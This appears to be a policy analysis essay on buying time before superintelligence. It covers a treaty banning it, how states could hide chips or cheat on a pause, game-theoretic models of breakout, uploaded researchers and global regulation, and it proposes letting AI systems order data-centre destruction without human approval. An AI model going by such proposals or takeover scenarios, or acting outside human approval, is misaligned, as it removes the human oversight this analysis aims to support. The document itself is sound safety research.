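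| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years | Stable international oversight, then a science of intelligence and ways to engineer safe AI |

Of the three, only the statement makes public support a condition of lifting the ban. This matters because people could reasonably reject even a superintelligence that its builders knew how to control. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists would have to agree or how anyone would measure public support.

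On the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti explained that a 20-year figure forces planners to check whether their measures would last that long. It also allows for how slowly governments build new institutions. Miotti compared today's AI research to the study of heat before anyone had a good way to measure temperature. Developers know that more computing power usually produces a more capable AI, but they can't predict exactly what it will be able to do.

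The last phase of *A Narrow Path* aims for powerful AI under human control, which Miotti distinguishes from superintelligence, so completing the plan would not necessarily end the ban. Miotti (2026) was still calling for a worldwide ban in June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

The MIRI draft passes only part of the exit test, because it describes sensible conditions for ending the ban but leaves them out of the treaty text. Under that text, the Executive Council could change the agreement whenever all its members agreed. The United States and China could therefore lift the ban together before anyone had solved alignment, even if every other country objected. Either one could also keep the ban forever by refusing to agree. Writing the conditions into the treaty and naming independent experts to judge them would help, though governments would probably argue over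 the experts too.

The treaty could also slow the research needed to lift the ban. Some critics would prefer to keep developing AI slowly under supervision, because alignment researchers benefit from more capable models and plenty of computing power. Supporters of a halt reply that an international body could approve particular experiments, and the draft already allows exceptions for safety evaluations. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI can be useful for the hardest alignment research without being too dangerous to build.

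Even a ban that is working may eventually become riskier to keep than to lift. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a secret project builds a superintelligence and causes a catastrophe, and that ending the ban today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Waiting another year makes sense only if it cuts the risk of ending the ban to below about 18.4%. If alignment research stalled, each extra year would increase the total risk. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might face this choice, but nobody has a good way to estimate either risk.

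### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, the worst known violation of an arms control treaty, shows what can happen when nobody checks compliance. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972, promising not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973–74 that officially developed medicines and vaccines. The programme worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and estimates of its peak workforce range from about 30,000 to 60,000 people.

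In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The United States suspected a violation and raised it with Moscow, but could not prove it.

Proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. By then it had been growing in secret for about 15 years. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991 and found equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, but their hosts still denied everything. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation, and Russia agreed to allow more visits. The arrangement soon broke down, and foreign inspectors never got into Russia's main military laboratories.

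The convention had no inspectors and did not require states to declare their laboratories. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the 1990s, governments tried to negotiate an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

Inspections might not have been enough by themselves. A tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, just as a chip that runs a chatbot can train a dangerous AI. The visits of 1991 were useful partly because Pasechnik had told the visitors where to look. Some Soviet scientists believed that the United States was also secretly breaking the convention, although it had given up its biological weapons in 1969. Good inspections could have reassured these scientists as well as exposed the Soviet program.

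The MIRI draft fixes many of these weaknesses. States would have to declare their sites and admit inspectors, and people who reported violations could get asylum for themselves and their families. But the United States and China could each veto challenge inspections, which would recreate the old problem for the two most important countries.

### What inspectors could and couldn't find

Very large AI projects would be hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the building, the power lines and the heat.

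| Violation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Hiding 10,000 or more H100s in one place | Good |
| Hiding about 1,000 H100s | Unclear |
| Hiding fewer than 100 H100s | Poor |
| Illegal training at a declared site | Fairly good with inspectors present, but not yet reliable remotely |
| Training spread over many small hidden sites | Poor, especially if methods improve |
| Developing a better algorithm in a small group | Poor unless someone reports it |
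| Openly leaving the agreement and starting to train | Certain, but detection doesn't stop it |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways to detect these violations. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because a few factories make nearly all the chips and developers are getting better at making scattered data centres work as one. A state breaking a ban would have reason to scatter its chips, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small sites.

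At declared sites, inspectors could make large training runs very inefficient by allowing fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still serve customers, because running a finished model sends little more than text, while training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data about how to update the model. Better methods of training over slow connections would make this approach less effective, which is one reason the draft restricts research on such methods.

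Another method puts a secure processor next to each AI chip to record what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. But most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, and a government that owns the chips has plenty of time to try to tamper with them. For now, the best substitute is on-site inspectors.

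Unaccounted-for chips may be a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If the government secretly gathered 1,000 of them, 1% of the lower figure, it could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ calculations in about 12 days.

The research ban is even harder to check, because a small group with ordinary computers could do important work. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) called this one of the plan's weak points. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, spying and informants.

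The Soviet case suggests that informants can take a long time to expose a secret programme. If 30,000 people worked on the programme for 15 years before one of them exposed it, that is one decisive report for every 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 people would stay hidden for 900 years on average. This estimate is far too pessimistic, since leaving the Soviet Union was very difficult and the draft treaty would protect and help informants. But even if people were a thousand times as likely to speak up, the project would stay hidden for about 11 months on average, which could be enough time to find a much better algorithm.

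The draft also assumes that governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous AI. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That is harder to believe in December 2026, when AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. A ban signed now would probably have to control how people use existing models as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues expected controlling use to require more invasive monitoring and warned that it might become impossible.

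### Objections to the ban

The most obvious objection is that governments don't want a ban. The authors agree that they don't yet, but MIRI replies that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a frightening accident or a surge of public support. In the meantime, the United States and China could take smaller steps:

1. They promise not to use AI for some purposes, such as a first cyberattack on power grids or hospitals, and start tracking their own chips.
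2. They set up secure lines between officials, tell each other about their most important AI systems every year and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. They put the full agreement into effect and bring in other countries.
5. The world works on alignment and the other problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

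The early steps would be useful even if the full ban never came, because they would make misunderstandings less likely. But they could take years, while chips spread and existing AIs become better at research. The money at stake is another obstacle. Scher contrasts AI with the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted. The market for those chemicals was worth roughly $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion in August 2025. A market's size and a company's value aren't directly comparable, but the AI industry clearly has far more to lose than the chemical makers did.

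Others fear that a ban would give governments too much power to watch people. Officials could misuse their lists of researchers and their control over data centres, especially in countries with weak courts. Scher and colleagues answer that the current race threatens freedom more, because an aligned superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people more power than anyone has ever had. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research, and that narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance for a long time to prevent a danger that might not have arrived anyway.

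A long ban would also delay any benefits superintelligence could bring. The authors accept this delay and point out that people could keep today's models and develop AI for particular uses, such as medicine. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry. But specialised systems may not be an adequate substitute for a much more capable general AI, and people who are old or seriously ill might die before one is built. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, which suggests that these people could rationally prefer to take the chance. Future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe, have more reason to want the delay.

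Finally, those who break a ban could gain an advantage because their rivals would have stopped. Scher replies that cheating would gain them nothing, since a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. This argument, like threats of sabotage, works best on the leaders who are already most inclined to hold back.

Leaving the world's AI chips in place makes cheating faster. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need ten years or more to rebuild them, giving others far more time to react. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they expect monitoring to work. If governments were less confident, they could put each country's data centres in neutral states, or fit chips with locks that disable them unless several governments keep renewing their permission. The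 United States and China could also install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, although each would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated crisis.

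## A five-year pause agreed between the United States and China

The MIRI draft would let states keep their AI chips during a ban. Plan A, a less restrictive proposal, would have them build far more chips while slowing AI down. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario describes what they think governments should do, not what they expect to happen.

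In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and to declare their computing power. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Both countries halt training for a while, then resume it under joint rules that require companies to publish their algorithms but keep their models' weights secret. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035. The two countries then pause frontier development for five years and restart in 2040.

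*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the co-authors, explains that the slowdown is meant to let capable AIs do much of the alignment research and let developers use safer methods that need more computing power. For example, people can check an AI that reasons in ordinary language more easily than one that reasons in internal numbers, but the AI that uses ordinary language may need more chips to do equally well. The plan relies on chips because inspectors can guard a data centre, whereas a better algorithm is hard to contain.

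The post puts the chance of a great future at 95% after ten well-run years of Plan A, 50% after a crude slowdown that only caps computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much the plan depends on what people do with the time.

### A model of cheating

All those new chips would also help a country that broke the agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how this affects a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower. Capability, *F*, runs from 0, an AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability grows at the rate

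d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*),

where *K* is the leader's computing power, *x* is the share it spends on making AI more capable, and φ(*F*) measures how much AI speeds up the research. φ rises tenfold as *F* goes from 0 to 1. Computing power doubles every six months, but because of the square root, the research it supports doubles only every twelve. At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

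The follower starts six months behind. It does its own research and also copies the leader, which closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. Copying accounts for 81% of its progress at first but slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

During the pause, both countries stop raising *F* and continue safety research. A breakout begins when one of them secretly resumes raising *F*. Gan treats a breakout by the follower as decisive if the follower overtakes the leader's frozen capability before the leader can restart. The response window, *w*, is the time available for detecting the breakout.

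This window shrinks even if both countries comply, because the capability gap stays the same while the computing power the follower could use to close it grows. A follower that broke out at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. After one year of compliance it would need 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74 months.

### When cheating pays

Gan gives each country the same payoffs:

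| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause (*C*) | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time (*T*) | 3.2 |
| Both race (*R*) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out (*S*) | 0.6 |

Each country gets 1 for surviving. Control over the future is worth 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

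Inspectors look for breakouts with intensity *m*, the average number of times per month that they would detect one. They miss a breakout for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*). If they find it in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when

e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R* ≤ *C*.

With Gan's payoffs, this means *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

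Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. A mutual pause gives each country only 1.5 more than a race does, so a country will accept an *m* of at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If it is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

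| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

By month 24 each country would do better to race, which pays 1.0. The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9.

In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even if it fails to catch most breakouts in time. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring sufficient for deterrence would catch only 32% in time. Even if both countries spent the most they were willing to, 51% would succeed. Because the monitoring works by making cheating too risky to be worthwhile, it gives little protection against a leader who misjudges the odds or likes taking risks.

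### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Last month when the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
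| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never worthwhile |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader would win only 45% of the control in a race | 25.7 |

Shared safety research makes the pause safer, and so more valuable, but does not slow a breakout. In the example, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The countries would also have to verify the safety research, but inspectors already checking the pause might do this with little extra work.

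Unequal stakes can shorten or lengthen the agreement, depending on which country they favour. During the pause, the follower is harder to deter than the leader because the time it needs for a breakout keeps shrinking, while Gan holds the leader's fixed at 12 months. If the follower expects only 45% of the control in a race, it gains less from a pause that preserves its share, so a breakout becomes more tempting and it will pay less for monitoring. If it expects 55%, the opposite happens and the agreement lasts longer.

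The results for similar countries are a problem for Plan A, which deliberately makes countries more alike by publishing algorithms and letting companies around the world catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Two fully equal countries have no gap to close, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a country that broke out at the start of the pause would need 12 months to gain such a lead, the agreement is worthwhile until month 12.4, but if it would need only six months, the agreement is never worthwhile.

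### Whether five years is too long

Gan's main example uses a three-year pause, but extending it to five years wouldn't slow the growth of computing power. The agreement would reach its limit at month 18.9, with more than three years of Plan A's pause remaining. Halving the cost of monitoring would move the limit to about month 37 under the same equations. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth as much as Gan assumes for the agreement to last the full five years.

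However, Gan's computing power grows fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years. Plan A expects much slower growth by then. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), an essay by Tom Davidson, quotes one of the plan's supplements as giving annual growth of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude from 2034 to 2040, which means between 1.3-fold and twofold. Putting those rates into Gan's equations changes the answer a great deal:

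| Yearly growth in computing power | Limit with a follower six months behind | Limit with equal countries, if a 12-month breakout is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold (Gan) | Month 18.9 | Month 12.4 |
| Twofold | About month 42 | About month 22 |
| 1.6-fold | About month 65 | About month 32 |
| 1.3-fold | About month 134 | About month 60 |

The agreement has to last until about month 53, because a breakout that started later could not succeed before the scheduled restart. A five-year pause is therefore outside the safe range at Gan's growth rate, but within it at 1.6-fold growth if China stays six months behind. If the two countries are level, growth has to be close to the bottom of Plan A's range for five years to be safe.

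These calculations may still be too optimistic, because Gan's pause begins at *F* = 0 and Plan A's begins near *F* = 1. According to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, superintelligence would come only two months after AI that surpasses the top experts if nobody slowed development. If a country could use most of its chips for a secret breakout of that length, the window would already be well below 6.89 months on the first day of the pause.

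A breakout would be slower if it had to rely on hidden chips. The post on Plan A's insights cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. If inspectors could also stop that hidden stock from growing, compliance would no longer shorten the window. In Gan's model, the window would stay at about 15 months throughout the pause if the follower's research capacity were fixed. Limiting the computing power available to a cheat may therefore matter more than limiting the world's total.

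### Assumptions about the two governments

Month 18.9 is only an illustration. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also invented. Changing only the risks can greatly change the result. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a race between the two countries has an 80% chance. With risks that high, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart is not believable until safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous. The agreement is then workable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff has only a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable at once, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

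The definition of a decisive breakout is also debatable. If the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the frozen frontier, but the leader still reaches *F* = 1 first, at month 39.6. Cheating is decisive in this case only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something important, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

Gan's model leaves out false alarms and assumes that each government knows how capable the other's AI is. False alarms and uncertainty about capabilities would be as much of a problem for a pause as for threats of sabotage. The model also includes only two countries, but Plan A projects that the rest of the world will hold 45% of computing power by 2040, compared with 35% for the United States and 20% for China. Each additional country able to break out of the pause would need to be deterred, and two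 of them could cheat together.

Friedman's more basic objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that inspectors can help show whether a state has broken its promises, but they can't give it a reason to keep them after its leaders or relative power change. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, note that economic growth would roughly double every year during the slowdown and that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments would have to keep the agreement through this upheaval, so payoffs estimated in 2029 could be badly out of date by 2035.

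Plan A's supporters also expect problems. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the yearly risk is constant, that implies about a 29% chance over a five-year pause. The post separately gives about a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the agreement or is about to.

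### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

The proposed safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could easily attack the other's. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its machines before its rival could seize them. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running.

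This could deter cheating better than a return to racing would. If a country caught cheating in Gan's example were certain to end up with 0 instead of 1.0, the critical window would fall to about 4.4 months and the agreement would last until about month 31.

Forethought doubts that a violation could be stopped in time once computing power has grown. Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase might make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The effect is weaker in Gan's model, where ten times the computing power makes research only about three times as fast. If Forethought is right, inspectors who needed a few days to confirm a violation in 2040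 would be too late.

Even if it detected cheating instantly, the victim might not want to retaliate. If the United States cheated and China retaliated, both would lose their data centres. They would fall back on reserves that reflect their positions before the deal, leaving China with about a tenth of American computing power, down from about half. The United States might also have copied its new model elsewhere. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy. The essay suggests letting reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but a single false alarm could be ruinous.

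Its other suggestion is to reverse Plan A's method by banning new chip production and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, this would stop the window from shrinking. The disadvantages are that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that developers would have less computing power to spend on safer designs. But governments that began this way could allow more chips later if alignment turned out to need them. If they built the chips first and then found they couldn't detect cheating, they would have to persuade the chips' owners to destroy most of a booming economy.

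## Buying time for fast-running human researchers

Alignment researchers could do far more with a five-year pause if they thought faster. In one of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act, a limited AI copies fifty researchers into software and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Together, the copies would do 500,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. Even a pause as short as OpenAI's eleven days would give each copy about 300 years.

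### The fifty researchers

The AI in Arbital's scenario can build molecular nanotechnology, but its makers have kept it from modelling human minds in much detail, which should make it less able to manipulate them. They ask it for a device that scans brains and runs them at high speed with as few errors as possible. The AI has to work out how to do this without running whole human brains as tests.

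The copies, usually called uploads, do nothing to stop rival projects, and they might fail to solve alignment. Arbital still counts the act as pivotal because it would greatly improve the odds. The fifty researchers would otherwise be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, but as uploads they could do "decades or centuries of unrushed serial research" before any rival finished. Arbital illustrates this kind of act with the card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90%.

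Arbital contrasts the uploads with an AI that can only prove mathematical theorems. That AI might help alignment research a little, but many other things also advance mathematics. Nobody else would be making uploads, so creating them could decide the outcome by itself.

Solving alignment would not by itself end the acute risk period. The uploads, or somebody they advised, would still have to build an aligned AI and use it to protect the world from other people's AIs. The scans could also be dangerous if the wrong people got them. Arbital's list of possible existential catastrophes includes a brain scan so detailed that it reveals how the cortex works and quickly leads to a misaligned AI built on the same principles.

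### Thinking time and calendar time

Half a million people working for one year would also do 500,000 researcher-years of work, but they would have only a year to build on each other's results, while the uploads would have 10,000 years. That is a big advantage for the uploads if progress depends more on how long people have studied a problem than on how many of them there are.

However, the uploads' experiments would not speed up with them. A calculation that takes one second would seem to take almost three hours, and a three-month training run would seem to take 2,500 years. If a research programme takes *N* years at normal speed, a share *f* of it can't be accelerated and the rest goes *s* times as fast, it takes

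*N* × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

calendar years. For a fifty-year programme and uploads running at 10,000 times normal speed, this gives:

| Share of the work that can't speed up | Calendar time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 days |
| 1% | 6 months |
| 10% | 5 years |
| 50% | 25 years |

If a tenth of the work consists of waiting for experiments, the uploads finish at most about ten times sooner than ordinary researchers, even if they run a million times faster. They might need fewer experiments, since they could spend centuries planning each one. But nobody knows how much of alignment people can work out by thinking alone.

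The same arithmetic applies to the "long reflection" that Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have discussed, a period in which humanity is safe and works out what kind of future it wants. One defender of MIRI's chain thought that uploads could complete the reflection in a few calendar years without making it less thorough. That may be right about the speed, since moral philosophy needs few experiments. But if only fifty people were uploaded, they would reflect for 30,000 years while everybody else lived through three, and the rest of humanity might not accept their conclusions. The defender also expected that fully aligning an AI with human values would first take decades of experience with working AGI, some of which might have to come at normal speed.

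### How far away uploading is

Nobody is close to uploading a person. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Scientists had fully checked the shapes of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of a whole brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives before compression.

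A wiring diagram is also not enough. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems ran a copy of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, in a simulated body. The copy could walk and groom itself, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that it could not form memories, because the model left out how connections change with experience. A human upload that could not form memories would be useless for research.

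Some projects aim for a model that behaves like a brain without copying one cell by cell. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though it notes doubts about whether this is feasible. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which works the way the original brain does, from a simulation, which only produces similar output. A language model trained on somebody's diary might write just like the author but would probably invent any memory the diary left out. This difference could be dangerous in alignment research, because a simulation of a trustworthy researcher might not share the researcher's motives and would then need to be aligned itself.

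Computing power is another obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that modelling one mouse neuron in real time takes 300,000 to 4 million calculations per second. If human neurons took the same, running fifty human brains at 10,000 times normal speed would need between 13 million and 170 million H100 chips. Even that many might not reach this speed, because the chips have to exchange data. A program that updates every neuron once per simulated millisecond would have to do so every 100 nanoseconds, and light travels only 30 metres in that time.

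Arbital's AI might overcome these obstacles by inventing better scanners and computers, but its makers would have to align an AI capable of such inventions before they had any uploads to help them. Slower uploads would be easier to run, and at 100 times normal speed, a six-month lead would still give them fifty subjective years.

### Does a pivotal act have to buy "ample time"?

Thomas Cederborg started a dispute about this with a LessWrong post, *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to the title, arguing that "something which does not buy ample time is not a pivotal act". Martin Randall replied that in Arbital's own example, uploading the fifty researchers is pivotal even though they might not succeed. Wentworth marked that he agreed with this reply.

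Cederborg changed the title to say that shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy much time. The old title implied that launching the AI was good, which Cederborg had not meant to claim. An AI that stops all rivals makes extinction less likely, but it could also raise the chance that somebody succeeds in building an AI with terrible goals.

Randall was right about the definition, which requires a large improvement in the odds and doesn't mention time. But the fifty researchers are an awkward counterexample because Arbital describes them as having "practically-unlimited time to check their work", so they do get ample time, though not more calendar time. Enhancing human intelligence, which is also on Arbital's list, is a better counterexample because it could greatly improve the odds without slowing any rival or giving anybody more years to think.

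Cederborg mainly argues that even after somebody had shut down all rival projects, humanity might not be able to take as long as it liked. Many people assume it could, and Wentworth's version still describes what they expect from a pivotal act.

### Deadlines that remain without rivals

Cederborg distinguishes between external time pressure, which comes from competing projects, and internal time pressure, which comes from conflicts among the people who control the AI. Cederborg describes a world where almost everything else has gone well to show that internal time pressure can be enough to cause a disaster.

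In one scenario, someone called Dave launches an AI that permanently shuts down every unauthorised AI project and ensures that any later AI will have exactly the goals its designers intend. People must then quickly launch a "sovereign AI", which acts in the world without waiting for orders. They have many proposals for its goals, and all but one would turn out well. The bad one, which sounds fair, adds up everyone's preferences after rescaling them so that each person's vary by the same amount. An AI with this goal would make life very pleasant while gently shrinking the population, and humanity would die out within a few dozen generations.

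Nobody has noticed this flaw. Dave's AI can't point it out, because Dave designed it not to discuss what goals a sovereign AI should have, so that it wouldn't accidentally influence the choice. People add a final safeguard, a simulated mind with the power to veto the launch, but it turns out to be too anxious to object to a world where nobody suffers. If supporters of the flawed proposal win the political contest, humanity goes extinct.

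The deadline comes entirely from the assumption, unexplained in this scenario, that internal pressure forces a quick launch. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, which builds on Cederborg's earlier posts, suggests some causes. If rival governments jointly controlled the AI, they might act before their coalition collapsed or before an election in one of their countries. A leader might want the decision made before leaving office, and a shrinking majority might want to act while it could still win the vote. For example, if a launch needs two thirds of the vote and support for one proposal is at 72% but falling by two points a year, its supporters have less than three years to approve it.

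Pressures like these are common in politics, so some internal time pressure seems likely. It is less clear that this pressure would force an irreversible decision within a few years. The people in charge would have to fear losing influence more than they feared a hidden flaw, and the rules would have to let a temporary majority make permanent decisions for everyone. Requiring two referendums ten years apart would remove much of the reason to hurry, if people trusted the rule to last.

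The assumption that a flaw could go unnoticed is easier to defend. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. In one published version, simulated delegates, one for each person, would negotiate over what the AI should do. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis* points out that the negotiating rules gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake. This flaw went unnoticed for years, although the proposal was fairly well known.

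Uploads could face internal deadlines too. In the opening scenario of Cederborg's post, a group of people repeatedly enhance their own intelligence, testing each new method on only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. An AI then uploads them and removes all outside pressure. The most recently enhanced quarter realise that the last method changed their values. A majority of the others could vote to exclude them on finding out, so the changed members have a reason to push for an early launch, and they may be the most persuasive people in the group. Cederborg admits that each added detail makes the story less likely, and uses it only to show that such a path exists, not to estimate its probability.

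Thinking faster doesn't help with this kind of deadline, because the conflict speeds up too. If the others would need a year of their own time to discover the change, that year would last 53 minutes in the outside world. Even if the chance of some faction forcing a bad launch were only 0.1% per year of thinking time, the uploads would have only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 years of work, which would take about five weeks of outside time. They would do better to stop once they had a good enough answer than to use all the time available.

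### Making people smarter

Enhancing human intelligence does not require copying anyone. According to Arbital, though, an expensive method that added the equivalent of five IQ points, and did not work reliably on people who were already very smart, would not be significant enough.

Timing is the main difficulty. Gene-edited embryos would take about twenty years to grow into researchers, so this method would also need something like the decades-long treaty ban. Enhancing adults would be much quicker, but no existing method comes close to meeting Arbital's standard.

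Enhanced people might also be better at building an AI than at choosing its goals. Cederborg compares these two skills to putting a man on the Moon and predicting how the Moon programme will affect society. The first successful enhancement project might select only for technical skill. The best judge of an AI's goals among a few hundred enhanced people could then be worse than the best among billions of ordinary people. Cederborg therefore wants people to start looking for flaws in proposed goals now, while there is no deadline.

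### When the time gained is enough

Whatever the method, an act gains enough time only if it provides more calendar time than the remaining work needs. Both amounts are very uncertain, so comparing a single estimate of each can mislead. Suppose a restriction is equally likely to last 5 or 20 years, and alignment is equally likely to need 10, 30 or 100 years of research at ordinary speed. The work is finished in time in only one of the six combinations, a 17% chance. If researchers could do all of it ten times as fast, the chance would rise to 83%. If a tenth of the work could not be sped up, the chance would be 67%.

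The researchers must also be able to work under the restriction. An act that destroyed the world's AI chips would destroy the most obvious machines for running uploads. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI treaty would allow outside monitored sites, could not run even one human brain at normal speed if human neurons need as much computing power as mouse neurons. Governments could make an exception for uploads at a monitored site, but they would have to trust its operators not to use the chips for a dangerous AI. A strict limit on chips would hinder enhanced humans less, because they would need far less computing power, at least for theoretical work. But the limit would probably have to last much longer for them.

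## Permanent protection by global enforcement or by trusted AI

Even if fast-thinking researchers solved alignment, somebody could ignore the solution and build a dangerous AI. On the strictest reading of the duration test, an act is sufficient only if nobody ever builds such an AI. Otto Barten's *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) defends this reading and argues that meeting it probably requires lasting worldwide regulation. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, replied in the comments that trustworthy AI could make a permanent ban unnecessary.

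### Why one aligned AI is not enough

Barten calls AI risk an evolutionary problem, arguing that somebody will eventually give a powerful AI a goal without limits, no matter how many safe AIs developers build, and that this one AI would be enough to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky's example of how an aligned AI could prevent this is melting every GPU. That would work only if something stopped people from ever making new ones. Barten points out that the AI might therefore have to keep destroying new hardware indefinitely.

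Barten sees three ways to get lasting protection, which could overlap:

1. An aligned AI carries out a pivotal act that stops all dangerous projects.
2. Governments limit everyone's access to advanced AI for as long as necessary.
3. Aligned AIs successfully defend the world against every unaligned one.

In 2023, Barten saw no sign that the leading companies were planning a pivotal act. Without one, solving alignment would still leave careless people free to run a superintelligence without safety measures, so governments would have to restrict access anyway. Rules strong enough to exclude almost everyone could also exclude the leading companies. If governments could keep such rules in force, they would remove the danger without solving alignment. Barten therefore thinks that people who want to prevent extinction should prioritize regulation over alignment research.

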